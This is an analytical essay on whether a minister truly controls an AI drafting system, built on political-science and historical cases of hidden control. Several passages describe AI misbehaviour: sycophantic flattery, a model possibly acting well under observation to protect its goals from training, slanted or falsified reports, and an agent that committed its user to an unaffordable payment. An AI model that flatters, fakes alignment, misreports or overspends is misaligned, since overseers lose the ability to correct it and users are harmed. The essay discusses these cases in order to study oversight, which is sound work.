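A minister can control what an AI system drafts without intervening. If the system predicts which letters the minister would send back and avoids writing them, all 1,000 awards may follow the minister's wishes without a single rejection. Override records don't show this control because they cover only the drafts the minister received.

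### The rule of anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described the problem in 1937, in *Modern Government in the Making*. When Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, was asked privately how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, he could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had forgotten that officials discussed almost every day how Parliament and the public would react to each possible move. They avoided policies that would have caused trouble, so they seldom had to reverse one.

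In Friedrich's most serious example, the public influenced a decision without doing anything. As war approached in 1914, Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, hesitated to make the country's position clear because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it was ready to fight alongside France and Russia.

Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions" is that if a person or group has caused even one reversal, they probably influence many other decisions in the same setting. A single rejected draft may therefore matter more than its share of the total suggests, since it shows the minister can refuse and sometimes will. The rule can't be used to infer influence where there have been no reversals. It also concerns influence, which is less than control. The British public, for example, could rule out some policies but didn't choose among the rest.

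Anticipating a person's reactions can even work against that person. In the earlier £12 million example, the system used information about what the minister would accept to get as much as possible for clubs, and the minister never refused.

Both few and many overrides are therefore compatible with control and with the lack of it:

| | The minister is in control | The minister is not in control |
|---|---|---|
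| Few overrides | The system drafts only what the minister wants | The minister approves whatever the system drafts |
| Many overrides | The system is often wrong and the minister catches nearly all its mistakes | The system is often wrong and the minister catches only some of its mistakes |

Two different distributions of control can produce the same visible behaviour, which is called observational equivalence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the minister is in control, then finds that the minister overrode only three of 1,000 drafts. If three overrides are equally likely whether or not the minister is in control, the auditor should still think the chance is 50%. A count of 300 overrides would also be ambiguous, because the minister could have overridden nearly all of 310 bad drafts or fewer than half of 700.

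### Was the Federal Trade Commission out of control?

American scholars argued over this problem in the case of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In the 1970s, the FTC tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children, sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, and investigated businesses from used-car dealers to undertakers. The Senate held hostile hearings in 1979. Over the next two years, Congress halted the advertising case and the most controversial investigations, and gave itself a veto over the FTC's rules.

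Many people concluded that the agency had acted unchecked while Congress wasn't paying attention. Congress rarely held hearings on what regulators were doing, gave little thought to their budgets and appointments, and often knew little about their work.

Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), replied that a Congress in full control would look much the same. Its committees could reward agencies through their budgets and influence the choice of appointees before any confirmation hearing, while committee staff monitored agencies informally. Hearings take a lot of time, so committees would save them for agencies that misbehaved. The better the threat of a hearing worked, the fewer hearings committees would need to hold. Rare hearings were therefore consistent with both theories, so Weingast and Moran looked for evidence that could distinguish between them.

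Some of the evidence was historical. Three senators who championed consumers, Warren Magnuson, Philip Hart and Frank Moss, held hearings on subjects that the FTC later took up. Congress confirmed the agency's power to make general consumer protection rules in 1975, and in 1977 it was still complaining that the FTC made them too slowly. Michael Pertschuk, who became the FTC's chairman that year, had been chief of staff of the Senate committee whose consumer subcommittee oversaw the agency.

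The subcommittee's membership then changed almost completely. It had 14 members in 1976. In 1977 it had six, only two of whom had served on it before, and average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. Weingast and Moran measured members' views by their scores from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group. These scores alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26 and its chairman's from 50 to 32, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38.

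Weingast and Moran also compared the subcommittee's scores with the FTC's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976. When the scores were higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer law that protects borrowers, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses. The FTC seemed to be following its subcommittee, which had hardly needed to intervene.

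This is better evidence than a count of hearings, but the analysis of cases stops in 1976, just before the turnover that would have provided the best test. In 1977, after the turnover, the subcommittee's average score was still above the Senate's, and most of the shift came later. The FTC didn't change course until Congress punished it. Weingast and Moran attribute the delay to the number of cases already under way and perhaps to Pertschuk's stubbornness. They may be right, and the events of 1979 do show that Congress could stop the FTC. But an agency that fully anticipated Congress's reaction would not have needed punishing, so anticipation had failed.

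Even if the FTC followed its subcommittee, Congress as a whole may not have been in control. Weingast and Moran themselves thought the real problem was that a few members could run an agency for the benefit of their own constituents.

### Rival explanations and hidden knowledge

The political scientist Terry Moe thought that the president, not Congress, was the dominant influence on agencies. *Bureaucracy* (2020) lists the question of which has more influence among the many on which research conflicts. The FTC's record from 1977 to 1979 fits Moe's view fairly well. The election that preceded the subcommittee's turnover also brought in a new president, Jimmy Carter, who appointed Pertschuk. For two years, the agency behaved more as its new chairman wanted than as its new overseers wanted.

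*Politics and Economic Inefficiency* (1982) contains letters from two other critics to Regulation, the magazine that had published the article. Paul Chassy pointed out that the FTC's staff had been most activist under President Nixon's appointees. He thought Robinson-Patman cases had declined because a chairman left, and other consumer cases because the agency had turned to writing general rules. He added that ADA scores could mislead, since the subcommittee's new chairman had a low score but a good record on consumer protection. Robert Katzmann objected that Weingast and Moran had ignored the House of Representatives, and that the turnover coincided with better lobbying by businesses and a change in public attitudes to regulation.

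Weingast and Moran accepted that the FTC's staff took the initiative and that the agency's internal workings affected its decisions. They compared these influences to the unions and skilled labour prices that a company has to consider when it plans a factory, even though it still builds the factory for profit. In their view, only congressional preferences could explain why the mix of cases changed from year to year.

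That reply depends heavily on the statistics. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran* reports that the analysis in the full version, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983), had serious problems and that the pair later redid it with Randall Calvert. Wikisum is an archive of graduate students' notes, and its compiler doesn't vouch for their accuracy. The case is stronger evidence that Congress influenced the FTC than that Congress controlled it.

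A more general objection is that threats don't work on an agency whose conduct nobody can judge. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, argue that delegation amounts to abdication if and only if the delegate knows so much more than the legislature that legislators can't tell helpful actions from harmful ones. Legislators may still be able to cut budgets and reject proposals, but they don't know when to do so.

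Suppose the supplier of the drafting system could gain £20,000 by slanting some drafts, but would lose a contract worth £1 million if the ministry found out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is £100,000, so slanting doesn't pay. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is £10,000, so slanting pays. The ministry has the same right to cancel the contract in both cases, and there may be no overrides in either.

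Legislators can learn more by monitoring an agency directly, asking it to report on itself, or listening to outsiders. Lupia and McCubbins point out that monitoring uses up time that delegation was meant to save, and that agencies and outsiders may both have reasons to mislead. They still conclude that Congress can manage these problems, because it has many ways to influence those reasons. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, likewise finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies because they carry an implied threat of legislation. The ministry could invite complaints from rejected applicants, who have good reason to look for mistakes, but a village that received a grant for an empty library probably wouldn't complain.

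### What happens when the leadership changes?

One way to break the equivalence is to find a sudden change in what the principal wants and check whether the delegate's output changes too. This is the intervention test again, but the change comes from an election or a reshuffle instead of an experimenter.

Suppose a new minister takes office who prefers libraries to robotics clubs. If the system's draft awards switch to libraries at once and the minister has nothing to reject, the lack of rejections is a sign that the minister is in control. If the minister has to reject 50 awards to clubs before the drafts change, the system responded to rejection but didn't anticipate it. If the drafts keep favouring clubs and the minister keeps signing them, the minister probably isn't in control.

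Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, followed the output of seven US agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations. All seven responded to political pressure. Appointments had the most effect, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations. Since the president and Congress share the power of appointment, this result doesn't settle whether Moe or Weingast and Moran were right about who dominates.

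Wood's earlier study of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which tracked enforcement of clean-air rules month by month from 1977 to 1985, shows why timing matters. According to Wikisum's *Wood*, enforcement jumped as soon as Reagan took office in January 1981, apparently because staff wanted to do as much as possible before he weakened the agency. It stayed high for several months after he had replaced the EPA's leaders with opponents of regulation, then fell that October, when the 1982 budget year began and large cuts that Congress had approved took effect. When the head of the EPA resigned under pressure from Congress in March 1983, enforcement immediately returned to its 1980 level and then kept rising.

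The EPA's staff anticipated what Reagan would do and did the opposite while they could, so anticipation doesn't always produce obedience. When Wood combined the monthly figures into annual ones, the resistance no longer showed and the agency seemed to follow the president closely. A ministry that compared grants only from one year to the next could also mistake resistance for obedience.

The investigative news organisation ProPublica reports that the US Department of Transportation has started 58% fewer pipeline enforcement cases than in the same period under President Biden. Former industry executives and lobbyists now hold top posts there, so a fall is what one would expect if the new leaders were in control. But comparing two periods can't show how much of the fall came from the leaders' preferences and how much from other changes, such as in the number of staff or violations.

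By the time of their joint study, Wood and Waterman considered it established that elected politicians can control agencies, and they wanted researchers to work out what makes this easier or harder. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control* reports little progress since, probably because such research requires data on the expertise, budgets and outside support of many agencies.

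### Obedience, flattery or a shared aim

An official has to think about how a superior will react, but an AI system may not need to. If developers train it on drafts that people approved or rejected, it becomes more likely to write the kinds of drafts that were approved. The finished system may then write drafts that the minister will sign, even if it does nothing like predicting the minister's reaction, because the anticipation happened during training.

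When such a system agrees with the minister, it may be obeying instructions. It may have its own aim that the minister happens to share, such as getting libraries built. Or it may be flattering the minister. AI researchers call this "sycophancy", which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of what they need.

Suppose the minister believes that 50 children use a village library, but the file lists 12. An obedient system reports 12 and then follows the minister's decision. A flattering system reports 50 or leaves the number out. Both systems draft the award, and the minister signs it.

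There is good evidence that models flatter users. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found that when Claude distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with them. Users tended to rate potentially distorting conversations highly, so training on such ratings could make a system more flattering. The models in that study date from late 2025, and their successors may flatter less. The models in So and Imas's experiments favoured cuts that would earn their supervisor a bonus, which is more like the behaviour of Friedrich's officials.

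Flattery makes it hard to say who is in control. A flattering system will do well on the preference test, because the minister likes the drafts. It may also do well on the intervention test, because the drafts change when the minister's opinions do. But if the minister wants children to use the libraries, and the grants go to libraries that the minister wrongly believes are busy, the minister controls who gets the money without achieving that goal. It would help to measure how many children use the libraries as well as which libraries receive grants.

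### Asking only for what the system will do

The minister may also anticipate the system. Suppose the system handles applications from theatres so badly that the minister has stopped asking for theatre grants. The minister makes 1,000 requests in a year, and the system carries out all of them. If the minister had another 200 wishes but didn't mention them, the system met only 1,000 of 1,200 wishes, or 83%.

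The minister may not notice the change. After years of working with the system, a minister may come to think of theatres as outside the programme, just as Foreign Office officials presumably stopped suggesting policies that Parliament would never accept. The system would then have some influence over the minister's goals, even if neither the system nor its developers had any view about theatres.

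The ministry could look for missing requests by asking the minister to list priorities before seeing what the system offers. It could also give the minister a capable human assistant for a month. If requests for theatres then appeared, the minister had probably been adapting to the software. This approach will miss wishes the minister has given up so completely that they no longer come to mind.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

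Obedience, flattery and a shared aim lead to different predictions once someone changes the conditions. In this example, the minister has been funding libraries, and the shared aim is to get them built.

| Change | Obedient system | Flattering system | System that wants libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister gives an order to fund clubs instead | Switches to clubs | Switches to clubs | Tries to keep funding libraries |
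| The minister praises clubs but leaves the instructions alone | Keeps funding libraries | Moves towards clubs | Keeps funding libraries |
| The system learns that nobody will read its summaries | Writes the same summaries | Writes less flattering ones | May slant them further towards libraries |

Reversing the minister's orders distinguishes a shared aim from obedience or flattery, but it can't distinguish obedience from flattery. To do that, the ministry could show the system the minister's opinion on a random half of, say, 200 applications and hide it on the rest. Suppose the drafts match the minister's opinion 90% of the time when the system can see it and 70% when it can't. Seeing the opinion then raises agreement by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 31.

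Some of that increase may be sensible. The minister might know the village, and a good adviser would take this into account. A stricter test is to have the minister state something the file clearly contradicts, such as a wrong number for the children who use a library. If the summary repeats the minister's number, deference to better knowledge probably doesn't explain it.

Unobserved conditions are harder to arrange. A system may not believe that nobody is watching, and it may behave differently if it recognises a test. Højmark and Newman found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about training, and a model that does this might behave well even when unobserved, to protect its goals from later training. A system that flatters out of habit may do so even without an audience, so unchanged summaries wouldn't rule out flattery. The developers may also retrain the system halfway through the experiment,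 and the ministry would then have to start again.

The ministry could avoid some of these problems by making the experiment part of its ordinary work. Throughout the year, it could hide the minister's opinion for a random half of all applications and record which version of the system wrote each draft. The system would then have no special test to recognise.

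## How did historians tell who ruled behind a nominal ruler?

To judge whether a king or his minister ruled, historians look at surviving evidence, such as who read the letters first, who could dismiss whom, and what happened when one of the two died or fell from power. They can't change a dead king's preferences to see whether his minister's policies change too. The surviving evidence has led them to revise their verdicts on several rulers once considered puppets.

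### Kings without power

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, until 751. By then the mayor of the palace, originally the head of the royal household, actually ran the government. The best-known account is Einhard's life of Charlemagne, from the early ninth century. Einhard writes that the last Merovingian kings had nothing left but the title. He describes a king who sat on his throne with long hair and a flowing beard, gave foreign envoys answers that others had taught him, lived off one poor estate and travelled by ox-cart.

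But Einhard was a courtier of the family that had taken the throne. Charlemagne's father, Pippin, was mayor of the palace when he deposed the last Merovingian king, Childeric III, and making Childeric look useless strengthened Pippin's claim.

Legal documents from the time suggest that the earlier kings still held some real power. Childebert III, who reigned from 694 to 711, presided over courts that ruled for monasteries and against two sons of the dominant mayor, one of whom was by then a mayor himself. A puppet king's court is unlikely to have ruled this way, unless the mayor's family was willing to lose a few cases to make the king look independent.

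The evidence that the last kings lacked control is stronger. After Theuderic IV died in 737, the mayor, Charles Martel, governed without a king until his own death in 741, and the government seems to have carried on much as before. This is about as close to an intervention test as early medieval history gets. In 743, Charles's sons put Childeric on the throne, probably because they faced rebellions, so the royal name was still useful even if the king controlled very little. Historians now tend to date the kings' loss of control later than Einhard's readers did.

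In Japan, the Fujiwara family never took the throne, but from the ninth century its leaders served as regents, first for child emperors and later for adult ones too. They married their daughters to emperors, so a regent was often the emperor's grandfather, and the sons of these marriages grew up among their mothers' relatives. Fujiwara no Michinaga, who dominated the court in the early eleventh century, was formally regent for only about a year. For most of his career, he relied on the right to inspect documents on their way to and from the emperor.

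The emperor held formal authority, but dismissing a regent could be very difficult. In 887, Emperor Uda issued an edict giving the regent Mototsune an old Chinese title that, on one reading, carried no duties. Mototsune did no government business for months, until Uda withdrew the edict. After Mototsune died in 891, Uda appointed no new regent and promoted a scholar from outside the family. Michinaga later pushed Emperor Sanjō, who was going blind, to abdicate in 1016 in favour of Michinaga's grandson.

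Policy changed when the family tie between the emperor and the Fujiwara regents broke. Go-Sanjō, who became emperor in 1068, was the first in about 170 years whose mother was not a Fujiwara. He set up an office to check the titles of private estates, including those of the Fujiwara. Courtiers' diaries show that the council of state went on debating and issuing orders under the regents. The regents therefore seem to have dominated the old institutions without replacing them, although historians once thought that the family's household office had replaced the government altogether.

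### Ministers whom a king could dismiss

Cardinal Richelieu was chief minister to Louis XIII of France from 1624 until he died in 1642. He supplied much of the king's information and had informants at court. In novels such as *The Three Musketeers*, Louis is a weak man whose minister runs the country.

In November 1630, Marie de' Medici demanded that her son, Louis XIII, dismiss Richelieu. For about a day, courtiers assumed that she had won, and some congratulated her. Louis then summoned Richelieu to Versailles and kept him in office. Marie's ally Michel de Marillac, who wanted peace with Spain and reform at home, lost his post as keeper of the seals, and Marie eventually went into exile. The episode became known as the Day of the Dupes.

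This is better evidence of who ruled than 18 years of royal signatures. Everyone at court, including Richelieu, believed that Louis could dismiss him, and the outcome depended on what Louis decided. It is also evidence about goals, because Marillac and Richelieu stood for different policies. When Louis chose Richelieu, he also chose to confront Spain.

When Richelieu died, Louis kept the other ministers and continued the war, which may mean the policy had been the king's all along. But one of those ministers was Richelieu's protégé Mazarin, and Louis died five months later, too soon to show what he would have done without Richelieu's people around him. Several modern works, including A. Lloyd Moote's biography *Louis XIII, the Just* (1989), give the king a much more active role.

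Philip IV of Spain left even more to the Count-Duke of Olivares, his chief minister for about two decades. Olivares's household offices put him in charge of the king's private rooms and stables, so he could be with Philip when the king dressed and went riding. Olivares's critics had trouble speaking to the king in private. Philip nevertheless dismissed him in January 1643, after Catalonia and Portugal had rebelled.

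Philip announced that he would govern by himself, but the wars continued, and within a few years Olivares's nephew, Luis de Haro, was doing much of his uncle's old job. Olivares may still have made a difference, because a king can't end a war with France just by changing ministers, and some of Olivares's plans, such as making all of Philip's kingdoms share the cost of defence, had already collapsed. J. H. Elliott's *Richelieu and Olivares* (1984) portrays both ministers as men who had to work constantly to keep their masters' confidence. R. A. Stradling later argued that Philip was more involved in government than his reputation suggests.

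So both kings pass the reversal test. But Philip took more than 20 years to dismiss Olivares, who for most of that time had a large say in what the king heard about how things were going.

### Approval in red ink

In Ming China, someone else could write even the emperor's approval. Senior officials drafted a reply to each document addressed to the emperor, and he approved it in red ink. Later emperors left much of the red-ink writing to palace eunuchs. Under the Tianqi Emperor, who came to the throne as a teenager in 1620, the most powerful eunuch was Wei Zhongxian, who also ran the secret police. Wei was probably illiterate and relied on colleagues to read for him.

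In 1624, an official named Yang Lian accused Wei of 24 crimes. The Tianqi emperor sided with Wei, and Yang died in prison the following year. Historians can't easily tell how much the emperor understood of the charges, because Wei and his allies controlled much of what reached him. According to a famous story, Wei would bring up government business when the emperor was absorbed in carpentry, and the emperor would tell him to deal with it. The story may be true, but it suits Wei's enemies, whose writings shaped the official history compiled under the next dynasty.

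Events after Tianqi's death in September 1627 are better documented. His brother succeeded him as the Chongzhen Emperor and within three months had sent Wei away from the capital. Wei hanged himself on the journey. The court then punished his allies and restored the reputations of officials he had persecuted. The office of emperor had therefore carried the power to remove Wei all along, but it is less clear whether Tianqi knew enough to use it.

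### A president behind a closed door

On 2 October 1919, US President Woodrow Wilson had a stroke that paralysed his left side. He kept the office and all its formal authority until March 1921. His wife, Edith Wilson, and his doctor decided who could see him. Most papers went through her, and some never reached him. In her 1939 memoir, she insisted that her only decisions on public affairs were what was important and "when to present matters to my husband".

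In late October, the White House vetoed the law enforcing Prohibition. Wilson's secretary, Joseph Tumulty, had drafted the veto, and Wilson was so ill that historians doubt he had much to do with it. Congress overrode the veto almost immediately.

On the issue he cared about most, Wilson seems to have made his own decision. The Senate would not approve the Treaty of Versailles, which set up the League of Nations, without reservations that he rejected. By her own account, Edith Wilson begged him to accept them and he refused. She had reasons to tell it this way, but his refusal matches what he had argued before the stroke. He could also still dismiss people when he knew what they were doing. In February 1920, he forced out his secretary of state, Robert Lansing, for calling cabinet meetings without him.

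The doctor's records, which became available to scholars around 1990, showed how serious Wilson's illness was and how much the White House had concealed. They strengthened the case that he was unfit to govern, but they didn't show that his wife governed in his place. Perhaps nobody dealt with some of the business that piled up outside his room. The change of president didn't settle whether Edith Wilson had governed either, because she left the White House with her husband.

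### Where the tests disagree

The table shows roughly who was in control according to each of the four tests. Several entries are judgments on which historians disagree.

| Case | Preferences | Reversal | Goals | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Merovingians and their mayors | Kings' wishes mostly unknown | Mayors | Mayors | Mayors |
| Emperors and Michinaga | Mostly Michinaga | Mostly Michinaga | Mostly Michinaga | Michinaga |
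| Louis XIII and Richelieu | Both, since they usually agreed | Louis | Louis in outline, Richelieu in detail | Mostly Richelieu |
| Philip IV and Olivares | Both, for most of the period | Philip | Mostly Olivares | Mostly Olivares |
| Tianqi and Wei | Probably Wei | Tianqi, at least on paper | Probably Wei | Wei |
| Woodrow and Edith Wilson | Woodrow on the treaty, otherwise unclear | Woodrow, if he knew | Woodrow | Edith |

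The tests agree in the first two cases, where the minister's family could choose or remove the ruler. They conflict in each of the other four, where the ruler could dismiss the person who controlled the information but depended on that person to learn of reasons to do so.

Historians have mostly resolved the conflict by looking for moments when someone other than the minister was able to put a case to the ruler. Marie de' Medici argued against Richelieu to Louis in 1630, and Louis kept him. Tianqi also kept his minister, but Yang Lian's accusations may never have reached him in a form he could judge. The two rulers had much the same right of dismissal, but Louis's decision is much better evidence of control because he had heard the case against Richelieu.

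### Experts and amateurs

A ruler could dismiss a favourite quickly, but Max Weber thought permanent officials were a more lasting problem. In the chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he argued that a political master facing trained officials is always in the position of an amateur facing experts, whether the master is a king, a parliament or a whole electorate. Officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret, even where secrecy serves only their own power.

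Weber believed that an absolute monarch was in some ways the weakest master. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but Weber says his officials ignored them as the passing notions of an amateur. A monarch with a parliament was better off, because he could learn from public criticism things his officials would not tell him. Weber therefore wanted parliaments to have the right to question officials under oath and inspect their files.

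But someone can be indispensable without being in control. Weber pointed out that otherwise slaves would have ruled every economy that depended on their labour.

A ruler who depends on experts can still overrule them. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy said one site looked to him like a football field, so he was relying entirely on analysts to know the missiles were there. Yet when his military chiefs urged him to bomb the sites, he ordered a naval blockade instead. Secret recordings of the meetings show him arguing with the chiefs. He could overrule them partly because he had other advisers, including a defence secretary who favoured a blockade, and partly because deciding how much risk of nuclear war to accept was not a technical question. Nobody in the room, including the experts, knew that Soviet forces in Cuba already had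 short-range nuclear weapons.

A minister with an AI drafting system should want to be in Kennedy's position. The minister can accept the system's count of library users and still reject its recommendation, as long as someone else can propose an alternative.

### Diella, a minister in name

Albania has tried the reverse arrangement, with software as the nominal office-holder and people behind it. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama unveiled Diella, an avatar of a woman in traditional costume, as minister of state for artificial intelligence, in charge of overseeing public procurement, according to the EU's security studies institute (EUISS, 2025). A week later, screens in parliament showed the avatar giving a speech that included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional" (DW). Opposition members banged on their desks and boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which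 passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber (Fortune, 2025).

Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use government services online, and in February 2026 it was technically still one. An IT expert quoted in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The actor whose face and voice the avatar uses was suing the government, saying she had agreed to their use only for the chatbot.

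By August, the government still described Diella's work on tenders as a future task and had not fully explained how it would be done. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) also reports that prosecutors accuse the heads of the state agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. None of the accused had been indicted, and the tenders in question did not include Diella's development. But if Diella starts to evaluate bids, the agency will be well placed to influence what information Diella receives and how it ranks the bids.

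Even Diella's formal authority is doubtful. In October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition lawmakers to strike down the parts of the presidential decrees that concern the virtual minister, largely because it found it had no power to review them. The court added that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, and that the case involved no specific constitutional office-holder whose appointment it could examine (Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026)). According to the text of the decision, the disputed wording could have a legal effect only on the prime minister (reprinted in the newspaper Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026)).

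Diella therefore resembles Einhard's Childeric, brought out on ceremonial occasions to give answers that others have prepared. Rama chose Diella's goals and is directly responsible for it. As far as the public evidence shows, no tender has yet depended on it.

### What carries over to AI systems

The historians' most useful habit is to ask who wrote the account. The story of the useless kings comes from Einhard, whom Pippin's descendants paid, and Edith Wilson is the main source for the claim that her own role was modest. A ministry's records of who decided what may similarly come from the AI system that does the drafting, or from a supplier that wants to keep its contract. An outsider's copy of the original files would be better evidence, just as the court judgments against the mayors' sons are better evidence than Einhard's account.

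Changes of ruler are useful evidence for AI systems too, and software is replaced more often than kings were. But a new version from the same developers may be like Mazarin succeeding Richelieu, or Haro succeeding Olivares. If the grants stay the same, the replacement may simply have learned from its predecessor or have the same patron.

A favourite also had interests that people could see. Richelieu built up one of the largest fortunes in France, and Michinaga put his grandsons on the throne, so contemporaries knew roughly what each stood to gain. A drafting system has no family whose advancement would reveal such an interest, and if it has a secret loyalty, the person who stands to gain may be someone nobody suspects.

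The comparison is weakest on dismissal. Olivares was one person, and once he had left Madrid he could no longer read the king's papers or speak to him in his rooms. If a minister cancels the contract for the drafting system, the finance ministry may still be using another copy of the same model to decide how much money the grants programme gets.

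## Can humans and AI systems share control?

So far, we have treated the minister and the AI system as rivals for control of the grants, but the team they form may be in control, just as people say that a company controls its factories. Or each may have a share of the control, like two investors who each own part of a building.

### What acting together requires

People can do the same thing at the same time without doing it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which it starts to rain and people scattered around a park all run to the same shelter. A dance company performing in the park might make the same movements, but only the dancers are acting together. Searle thinks the two groups differ in what they intend.

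According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, people share an intention to do something if each intends that they do it together and that their plans for it are compatible. Two people who want to paint a house together don't share that intention if one insists on green all over and the other on purple. But people can share an intention for different reasons. Politicians from rival parties, for example, may pass a law together even if each finds the other's motives unacceptable. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) summarises Bratman's account as also requiring participants to respond to each other, stay committed to the activity, and know all this about one another.

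Yao argues that AI agents create only a "functional illusion" of meeting these conditions. The agents divide a task into steps, adjust to feedback and keep going, so people trust them as partners, but the agents don't intend to do anything jointly. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

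Yao says that in this kind of arrangement, the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". But the "how" included spending more money than Heyneman had, so this way of sharing control may be less fair than it sounds. Writing the goal down more carefully might have helped, though *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out that a goal written in a form software can read may still mean different things to different team members, or go out of date.

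Yao doesn't test whether AI agents have intentions, and it is hard to see how anyone could test this directly. Even if AI agents do have intentions, Bratman's account doesn't fit the ministry well. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) limits the account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet. It doesn't cover an orchestra with a conductor, and the minister is supposed to have that kind of authority over the ministry.

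Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, thinks acting together requires a "joint commitment". If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast, Sue is entitled to complain, because he owes it to her to keep to a pace she can manage. People enter a joint commitment by openly expressing that they are ready for it, and nobody can leave without the others' agreement. Some critics find that last condition too strong.

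A drafting system can print a message saying that it is ready, but it is much less clear that either the system or the minister could owe the other anything. Gilbert's exit condition would also be dangerous here. The minister would need the system's agreement to stop using it, and so would have to give up the power of reversal in order to share control.

Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agents requires less of the members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and can act on both. A company, a court or a state can meet this definition if suitably organised. List's main argument is that social scientists can't explain what such bodies do without treating them as agents. Workers don't form a group agent just by striking together, because their individual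 aims are enough to explain the strike.

Members of a group agent don't have to share its goals. A physicist might have worked on American rockets in the 1960s to pay the mortgage, without caring whether the United States beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. An AI system could therefore be part of a group agent without intending anything jointly with anyone. List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

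### A decision that most members reject

The best-known argument for group agents is that a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose a committee of the minister, a civil servant and the AI system has to decide whether to fund a library. Under its rules, the committee should fund it if and only if the village is isolated and the building is sound.

| | Is the village isolated? | Is the building sound? | Fund the library? |
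|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civil servant | Yes | No | No |
| AI system | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

This is called the discursive dilemma. Most members think the village is isolated and most think the building is sound, but most are against funding the library. The library gets the money if the committee votes on the two questions and applies its rule to the answers, but not if it votes directly on the grant. With three questions instead of two, a committee of three can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts.

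Pettit argues that a group that votes on the reasons for a decision, and sticks to what follows from them, can have a mind of its own. Its decision makes sense given the group's judgments but not given most members' own conclusions. The encyclopedia gives the objection that if the members all follow this procedure because each wants the group to be consistent, their own intentions explain its consistency, and there is no need to assume a group mind. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a broader objection from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, that a corporation's actions always originate in its members and that a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense.

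To find out who is in control, it matters more that the committee's decision depends on its procedure and on what each member says. Whoever chose to have the committee vote on the reasons got the library funded, perhaps without having heard of the village. The AI system could have stopped the grant by falsely reporting that the building was unsound, which would have changed the majority on that question. The civil servant could have done the same by denying that the village was isolated. So even if the committee is an agent, its members can still compete for control of what it does.

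*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes counting a group as an agent if treating it as a single agent with its own goal successfully predicts what it will do when conditions change. This test doesn't require deciding whether the group has a mind. The paper's simplest example is a learning program with two parts: a critic that tries to predict rewards accurately, and an actor that chooses whatever the critic rates highly. The program as a whole behaves as if it aims at reward, though neither part does. Similarly, a minister who only tries to judge drafts accurately and an AI system that only tries to write drafts the minister will rate highly might together pursue good grants.

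They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. With a voting system that charges people for the effect of their votes on others, the prediction error was 95% lower than if they had assumed no change. The error was 89% lower when the median vote decided, and 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided. The same citizens can therefore form something like an agent under one voting rule but not under another.

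The simulation is deliberately simple, and passing the test is weak evidence about who is in control within the group. A country where the same citizen always decided would presumably be very easy to predict as a single agent, and so would a committee that always did what the AI system recommended.

A team can also lack a consistent goal even if each of its members has one. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) shows that this can happen when a human and an AI system take turns deciding. Suppose the minister prefers libraries to robotics clubs and clubs to theatres, while the system prefers clubs to theatres and theatres to libraries. If the minister chooses between libraries and clubs and the system makes the other two choices, the team picks libraries over clubs, clubs over theatres and theatres over libraries. The team then has no first choice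 among the three, so it would be odd to say that it is in control of getting what it wants most.

### Supervisor or fellow member?

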